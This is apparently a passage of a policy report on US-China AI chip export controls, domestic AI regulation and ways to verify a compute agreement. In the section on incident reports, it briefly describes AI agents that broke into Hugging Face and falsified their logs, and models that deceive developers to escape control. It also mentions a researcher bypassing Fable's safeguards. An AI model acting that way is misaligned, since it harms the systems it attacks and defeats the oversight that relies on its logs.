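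Malaysia avoided the restrictions drafted in July 2025 for sixteen months, probably more because of Washington than because of its own permit rule. Thailand avoided them for just as long, apparently without a comparable permit rule. The timing of the new rule also suggests American causes. It came four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over alleged ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The company denies diverting any to China.

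A better defence of the American decision is that Malaysia's permits apply when chips leave the country or pass through it, but Chinese companies had found a way to use chips that stayed there. Until November 2026 the controls mainly covered shipments, so a company that could not buy the newest chips could rent time on them in a Southeast Asian data centre. The disclosure duty would help with that problem, but the minister had only just announced it.

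Malaysia may still benefit when companies apply for licences. National Law Review reports that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. This links capacity to relief only weakly, because the rule sets no standard for taking Malaysia off the list and no date for a review. The Australia Group's pledge had the same gaps.

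The rule's penalties are much clearer. If a country tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict imports from it, lower its status in the export control system or blacklist the people involved.

Even in the five countries, chips for companies with headquarters in the United States or an American parent are exempt from the licence requirement, provided the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. If a Malaysian company and an American one both ran data centres in Johor under the same Malaysian inspectors, only the Malaysian company would need a licence. The exemption depends on the US government's authority over the owner, so better enforcement by Malaysia would not extend it to Malaysian firms.

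### Controlling the use of chips after delivery

The same rule also applies to data centres everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800:

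12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Even at their theoretical peak, that many chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier run requires, although a Chinese company might combine capacity from several unconnected data centres. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

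A data centre needs permission even if it bought its chips lawfully and only later begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that did so before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline face future export restrictions.

If Meldan's companies rented chips in a third country instead of importing them, the data centre could cut off their access within hours. Rented computing power would therefore be easier to withdraw than delivered hardware, so it might suit the early steps of a staged exchange, though Meldan would like it less for the same reason. Washington has so far used the idea to restrict China, but BIS will judge licence applications case by case and could approve some.

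BIS also reinterpreted its older rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now asserts the rules always covered chips used remotely when the main customer was a Chinese company, and that it advises companies that read them differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. A government considering whether to fulfil its commitments first would notice that Washington can reinterpret a rule after others have relied on it.

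The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which usually makes these decisions, stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A country that satisfies BIS may therefore still have to satisfy other offices.

### Selling H200s to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips in China. The H200s come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing, so the government arranged to collect its share as an import duty.

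The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the change into its rules the following month. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. An exporter may send China no more than half the volume of a chip that it sells in the United States. It must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must show that it has adequate security procedures, and the exporter must check that the buyer will not give unauthorised users remote access.

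Chinese companies could thus get better chips even though their government had promised nothing about AI in return. If this counts as relief at all, it comes in return for payment and with conditions on the seller and the buyer.

The revenue share could make the policy slightly more durable, because the US Treasury would lose income if a later government restored the ban. It also makes the ban a weaker bargaining tool, because Beijing has less reason to offer enforcement in exchange for chips that its companies can buy. The US could still offer the newest chips and high-bandwidth memory in a later deal.

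### The truce over unilateral measures

The clearest exchange of one unilateral measure for another followed two escalations in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September BIS published a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

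The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its amendments from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 rather than repealing them, so the restrictions would return automatically if nobody acted (Federal Register, 2025). China suspended its October controls for about the same period. Neither government had to go first, and each could restore its own measure if the other did, which made the truce easy to enforce without inspectors.

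Simultaneous suspension worked here because both measures were new and each side could reverse its own by decree. The affiliates rule had been in force for only six weeks. An inspectorate takes years to build, so Beijing could not exchange one for chip licences on a single day.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two leaders extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027. Fearon's argument about bargaining suggests that a short renewal is easier to agree on than a permanent promise. A short renewal also gives neither side a reason to invest in anything lasting. If a full year of relief is worth 1 to Meldan, as in the earlier illustration, two months are worth about 0.17, while enforcement capacity costs 4.

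The truce also left room for new restrictions. The November rule on remote access came during the extension, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. China could retaliate by not renewing its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

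### AI talks from Washington to Miami

The two governments discuss AI risks separately from chips. On 25 September 2026, after the Washington summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Following an executive order, US regulations now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

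Two months later, the sides had still only agreed in principle to explore a channel for notifying each other about serious AI risks and incidents, and its scope and operation were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The channel would require each government to learn about incidents at its own companies, but it would not by itself give either government the power to stop a company. Neither side offered to relax a control in exchange for it.

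Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the remote-access rule came out. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chip restrictions. The leaders also promised an action plan for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Even on trade, where both had already agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, the first accounts gave no starting date.

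They are due to meet once more in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and the truce expires on 10 January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that before then China needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team and avoid restoring its rare-earth controls.

A new US Congress also takes office in January, and Democrats have signalled they will press for strict controls on the most advanced AI chips. Trump appeared keen to treat these chips differently from less advanced ones, which American companies could keep selling. Any relaxation of controls agreed in Miami would therefore probably concern older chips, and Beijing would have to consider how long Congress would leave it in place.

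### The licence requirement on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could use export controls on AI models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter described earlier, which required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

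The letter relied on two powers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Regulators had previously controlled a model's weights or source code, but now they treated the model itself as the controlled item and access to it as an export.

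The reasons are less certain. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help attackers. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the letter was not public and that at least one security researcher disputed this description. It also warns that a series of such decisions can end up working like a rule that nobody has proposed or debated.

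On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing the requirement, it lifted it on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Most of this was still to be done, so the government lifted the requirement largely in return for promises.

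For users in other countries, the episode was a unilateral measure they could not undo. A hospital in Japan or a bank in Britain had broken no rule, and their governments could do nothing to restore access because only an American company could satisfy the American government. Allies that rely on American models have reason to remember this when Washington asks them to align their controls with its rules.

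The episode also complicates any promise to renounce export controls. The US government used an export law to make one of its own AI developers accept supervision, and the power to do that is part of enforcement capacity. If the US promised in a compute agreement not to apply that law to AI, it could lose this power. To keep it, the US would have to limit the promise to measures against the other parties, or first pass a domestic law that granted the same power.

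### Which order does each arrangement follow?

| Arrangement | What the other side did or promised | What the United States did | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Would secure data centres and align export controls | Offered larger chip quotas, then withdrew the offer | Capacity first, never tried |
| United Arab Emirates, 2025–2027 | Promised to prevent diversion and to invest in the US | Granted licences, then exempted approved buyers | Staged exchange |
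| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Humain accepted security and reporting conditions | Authorised up to 35,000 chips | Conditions attached to a licence |
| Malaysia, 2025–2026 | Required permits and agreed to cooperate on export controls | Reduced some tariffs, later required chip licences | Capacity first, no chip relief promised or given |
| H200 sales to China, from December 2025 | Nvidia pays 25%; buyers show security procedures | Reviews licences case by case | Relief for payment |
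| US-China truce, from November 2025 | Suspended rare-earth controls | Suspended the affiliates rule | Simultaneous suspension |
| US-China AI dialogue, from September 2026 | Agreed in principle to explore incident notices | Agreed to the same | No relief involved |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | The company promised security work and reports | Lifted the licence requirement | Relief mostly first |

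None of the seven arrangements between states contains a promise of domestic AI regulation, if that means rules on what developers may train or release. The arrangement with Anthropic comes closest, but it binds only one company, and no other government is a party to it. The rest regulate who may hold or use chips, or concern goods other than AI.

Today's deals therefore offer little evidence on whether a state would regulate its AI companies in return for relief, since nobody has made that offer. They are better evidence of how Washington rewards the enforcement it does request. The Emirates got more relief than Malaysia even though Malaysia had adopted a specific permit rule, which suggests that military and commercial ties counted for more than enforcement. The inference is not strong, because there are only two countries to compare and one of them has Megaspeed's data centres. Beijing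 might still conclude that ties matter more than enforcement, and it cannot offer Washington an alliance.

Some of what these countries are building would be useful in a compute agreement anyway. Malaysia intends to learn how many AI chips its data centres import and how much power they use. American exporters who rely on the exemption in the five countries must report each month the type and number of chips, the buyer, and the buyer's ultimate parent company. A regulator with such records could find many of the sites large enough for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would still need a law allowing it to stop such a run.

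## What can governments enforce against AI developers at home?

No AI law now in force in the United States, China or the European Union lets officials stop a training run because it is too large. American states and the EU use the size of a run to decide which developers have to report, while China reviews models before companies offer them to the public. None of the three has inspectors like Meldan's, who can cut off a data centre's electricity, so a compute agreement would need new legislation even where governments already regulate AI.

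| Element | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over training runs and data centres | No federal limit or register; state laws cover developers above 10²⁶ operations | Rules on training data for public services; energy reviews of new data centres | Developers notify models above 10²⁵ FLOP; data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report energy use |
| Duties to report | Incidents to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours from 2027 | Filing before public launch; major cyber incidents within hours | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
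| Technical staff | CAISI tests models by agreement; BIS has fewer than 200 special agents | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices | The AI Office, with more than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Warnings, fines, suspension of a service | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
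| Power to stop an activity | Export licences can block access to a model; no power over training as such | Can refuse or suspend a public service | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |

### State laws and federal promises in the United States

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), but some states have legislated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish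 a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline for reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators in California and New York had included outside audits in their bills but removed them.

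SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have helped to enforce a compute agreement by placing duties on companies that supply computing power and requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

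The federal government tests models only with their developers' consent. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order set up a voluntary 30-day review of cyber risks and disclaimed any licensing of models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's Lawfare essay *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (2026). Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, had told a House committee in April that American policy on AI risks was underdeveloped and largely left to companies, which cannot enforce safety policies alone. The June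 order did little to change that, since developers can still decline the review.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI made further promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. On 3 December the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the month and minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees review compliance by 31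 January.

A signatory that misses these dates would break a promise but no law. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, but nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force discussed no new laws or rules. It gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

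The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, is the bill that comes closest to giving the federal government power to stop developers. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). They would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that exceeded a treaty limit but showed no sign of danger would not meet this test, so Congress would have to make breach of the agreement a separate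 ground for an order.

Trahan is rewriting the bill to keep stricter state laws in force, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

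### How well does Washington enforce its chip controls?

The federal government has more experience policing chips than models. BIS, which enforces the export controls, employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, and has asked Congress for 290 more, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). That is about the size of Meldan's invented inspectorate, but BIS polices every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress gave the whole bureau about $191 million in fiscal 2024.

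BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out 88% of them. If there were a dozen such officers, each would have made about 135 checks, or more than two a week, leaving little time to count the chips in a large data centre.

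Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large cases account for much of the increase. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025. BIS investigations also led to 65 convictions that year.

Smugglers nevertheless moved many chips. According to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Epoch put their computing power at roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or produced itself. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but even the low end means the controls failed often.

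The Megaspeed case suggests that a shortage of agents is only part of the explanation. Commerce says it began investigating the Singapore company in 2024. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that Commerce's agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Four other parts of the government, including the Treasury and the State Department, had supported blacklisting Megaspeed, but Commerce added it to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal.

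Former officials told CBS News that additions to that list had come to "a complete stop". The last were made on 9 October 2025, and the list had not gone a full year without additions since 2008. The truce with China began a few weeks later, so the pause may have been a political choice. Inspectors seem to have done their job in the Megaspeed case, but stopping a violator also requires ministers to act.

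BIS has also lost capacity. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. According to RedState, The Atlantic reported that three or four agents at a time had been serving as bodyguards to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The department acknowledged temporary assignments, which it attributed to threats against him. It also said, without giving figures, that it had increased the number of agents. To enforce a compute threshold at home, the US government would probably have to build a separate inspectorate or enlarge BIS considerably.

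BIS has one power over models themselves, the export licence requirement that took two Anthropic models out of service in June. The requirement could also disrupt training, because a developer's foreign employees would need a licence to work on the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Many of them are presumably citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules do not treat as foreign, so the disruption would be smaller than that figure suggests. A company with enough American engineers could continue a training run of any size.

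### China reviews public services more closely than training

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, leads enforcement, and its provincial offices handle applications first. By the end of 2025, developers had completed the large-model filing for more than 700 models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

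Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and use it internally without making the filing.

The measures do regulate training data. Article 7 requires companies to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent where they use personal information. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, they should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of that data is illegal or harmful. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and ask about the origin, size and type of its training data. Officials could also ask how much compute a company used, but the measures do not make the answer a reason to refuse a filing.

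If a company breaks the measures, officials can fine it under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 lets officials warn the company and order it to correct the fault, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. As with the American licence requirement, officials can stop people from using the model, but the developer keeps it.

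Other Chinese agencies know a good deal about data centres. The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, requires an energy review for investment projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A data centre that draws 0.6 megawatts continuously would exceed that, and the smallest sites that satellites reliably detect draw more than ten times as much. China would therefore already have files on almost every site where a company could train a frontier model, although energy reviews contain little information about the chips inside.

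Beijing can also influence companies without a published rule. After Washington allowed limited sales of the H200, officials discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. American conditions on the sales may explain some of the delay.

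If Chinese officials can persuade Alibaba or Tencent to forgo better chips, they could probably persuade the companies to stay below a compute threshold. But China would find it hard to offer such informal pressure in a capacity-first exchange, because Washington cannot easily confirm that officials gave a private instruction or notice when they withdraw it.

### European powers since August 2026

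The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission should often hear of a model before its training ends. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

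The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a problem, it can ask the developer under Article 93 to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 101 sets the maximum fine for these developers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum that Graylin and Rosenwasser mention applies to practices the act bans.

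Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could gain $1 billion by hiding a large training run from regulators. California's fine of $1 million is a thousandth of that gain and would not deter the company even if the state caught every violator. The European fine could reach $1.5 billion, which would deter the company if the Commission imposed the full amount in at least two cases out of three.

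Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can keep a finished model from European customers but cannot forbid the training run that produced it. Most of the largest developers also train their models in the United States. The Commission can threaten them with the loss of the European market, but it has no inspectors who could enter their American data centres.

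The Commission reported that its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on model safety. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. There is little enforcement to judge yet, because the powers were only four months old at the start of December 2026, too short a time for a contested case to run from the first request for documents to a fine. Models already on the market in August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

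### Incident reports have to start at home

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in principle to explore would require much less of them than a compute threshold, but it too depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA in October 2026 that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

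Neither country has quite what Triolo describes. American developers report to state agencies, and their duties differ from state to state. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control. VOA mentions the July attack in which nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody, so the duty to report it would depend on whether the agents' falsified logs counted as that kind of deception. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is to build a federal reporting system for the laboratories. No federal statute yet requires them to use it.

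Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. The victim of an attack by an AI agent would have to report it, but a developer that saw one of its models behave dangerously in an internal test might not have to.

A reporting duty is therefore a plausible first step in a staged exchange. It puts little burden on companies and gives both governments practice in getting information from them. It also provides some evidence of good faith, because a government that never tells the other about an incident will look less credible once the press reports one.

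### Would American companies obey a treaty that Chinese companies ignored?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that a treaty would bind only the United States. They write that American companies would more or less obey because American courts and agencies enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They add that China is behind in AI and would gain from any rule that slows the leader. They would prefer that the United States deny China advanced technology unilaterally.

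Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the related claim that the United States would disarm unilaterally if it regulated its own AI companies. They point out that China has regulated algorithms since 2021 and generative AI since 2023, and that its industry has kept developing fast. Beijing has also discouraged H200 purchases, which they interpret as a sign that China is not putting the race for the most capable AI above every other goal.

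American compliance with treaties is less automatic than Dodge and Hochberg assume. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty obligation only if the treaty was written to have that effect or Congress has passed a law to implement it. A compute treaty would probably need such a law before it bound OpenAI. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing act until October 1998, and American chemical companies began to file the required declarations in 2000. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention doesn't allow such refusals for challenge inspections.

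Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of leaky controls also weakens their claim. They mention the servers that the American firms Dell and Supermicro supplied in the Singapore fraud case, and Chinese customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had closed its own service to them. (A footnote discloses that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing these examples.) The suppliers may have broken no law. But if the US government struggles to keep American technology from a rival, it would not find it easy to enforce a limit on its own leading companies either.

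The record on China is mixed. Dodge and Hochberg can point to Chinese companies that kept selling missile components for two decades after the pledge of 2000. But Chinese officials closed 15 pirate CD factories within weeks in 1996, and they now make developers file hundreds of models. These cases suggest that Beijing can control its companies when it wants to, but they do not show that it would want to under a compute treaty. The filing rules serve the party's interest in controlling what the public reads, whereas a compute threshold would hold back companies that the government regards as strategic.

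The H200 episode is also weaker evidence than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. By their own account, Beijing wanted to force demand towards Chinese chips. A government that expects a long contest might accept slower models now in return for an independent supply later.

Their broader reply answers the idea that any domestic rule is a form of disarmament. SB 53 has been in force since January, and American developers still lead. But neither SB 53 nor China's filing rules limit how large a model a company may train, so they don't test the effect of such a limit. If the limit were close to the frontier, Dodge and Hochberg would be right that the leader would give up more at first. Chan estimated in April that China's best models were several months or more behind American ones. A rule that only required companies to register large training runs would not make the leader give up more.

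The two countries also differ in how likely a violation is to become public. Americans learned about Megaspeed from former officials, newspapers and members of Congress, all of whom could criticise the government openly. A Chinese official who knew that a company had exceeded the threshold with Beijing's approval would have far fewer safe ways to reveal it. Washington could therefore expect its violations to become public more often than China's, even if both governments had the same law and the same number of inspectors.

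## Can compliance be checked before sanctions are given up?

Because Chinese violations are less likely to leak, Washington would have to rely more on inspections, and Beijing would want the same access in return. Foreign inspectors could already visit a declared data centre, count its chips and confirm that a switched-off site was still off. They could not yet determine what 100,000 running chips had computed without seeing code and data that the owner wants to keep secret. They also could not rule out a small undeclared data centre.

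According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors have to keep monitored chips within the rules, track new chips from the factory into monitored data centres, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The table sorts the main methods by readiness, mostly following the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Task | Usable now | Prototype or close to use | Still needs research |
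|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | On-site inspections, power meters, cloud providers' billing records | Limits on the connections between groups of chips | Tamper-resistant counters of operations, proofs of what a company trained, remote off-switches |
| Track new chips | Customs and sales records | A chip registry, location checks by response time, random recalls of chips | Location checks that withstand a hostile state |
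| Find undeclared chips | Satellites for large sites, whistleblowers, spies | Combinations of these methods | Reliable detection of small sites |

### What have the declared chips been doing?

The time inspectors have to catch a forbidden run depends on its size and on the number of chips. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak. On 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

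10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Suppose also that inspectors arrive at random, v times a year on average, and recognise a forbidden run whenever they find one in progress. Their chance of catching a run that lasts T years is 1 − e⁻ᵛᵀ. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Run | Chips | Duration | Chance of catching it with 12 visits a year | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
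|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 61% | 29 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 290 days | Over 99% | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 3 days | 9% | 290 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 290 days | Over 99% | 3 |

With a threshold of 10²⁶, monthly visits work fairly well. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, a 61% chance of detection deters violations worth up to about 55 to Meldan. If the two governments lower the threshold to 10²⁴, monthly visits to a data centre with 10,000 chips deter only violations worth up to about 8, so inspectors would have to live at the site or leave instruments there.

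Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Visiting each one three times a year would take roughly 1,000 to 4,000 visits, comparable to the 1,840 checks on buyers that BIS completed in fiscal 2025. Visiting each one 290 times a year would take at least 97,000. The estimate of sites is rough because it includes data centres without AI chips and probably misses some in China.

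Inspectors also have to recognise a forbidden training run, and a chip carrying one out looks the same from the outside as a chip doing lawful work. Software that analyses measurements such as power draw and network traffic can help to some extent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

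*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more thorough method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors check the register by re-running parts of the work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. In the paper's example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 69 million chip-hours. Since 100,000 chips supply 876 million chip-hours a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out such a run. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9%, and ordinary gaps in the records could hide a violation.

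Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of verification difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, partly because they count a complete shutdown as a last resort. If all the chips are in a monitored building and inspectors remain unsure what the chips are being used for, the power can be cut. This would stop a forbidden run, but it would also disrupt lawful users of the same data centre, such as hospitals and banks, so governments are unlikely to accept it as a routine method.

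A milder restriction would limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the constant updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine cables and network equipment but would not need to read any code. The restriction may become less effective over time, because developers are learning to train with less communication. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though these are small by frontier standards.

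### Following new chips

New chips are easier to control because few factories make them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and that production stop at any plant where this is impossible. Chinese chipmakers would have to admit inspectors too, since a registry of Nvidia chips alone would miss a growing share of China's computing power.

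Chips are harder to follow once they are on the market. Nvidia's chips often pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Tracing a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records is cheap, but sellers can forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

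Location checks based on response time have been rated highly effective. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometres away. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

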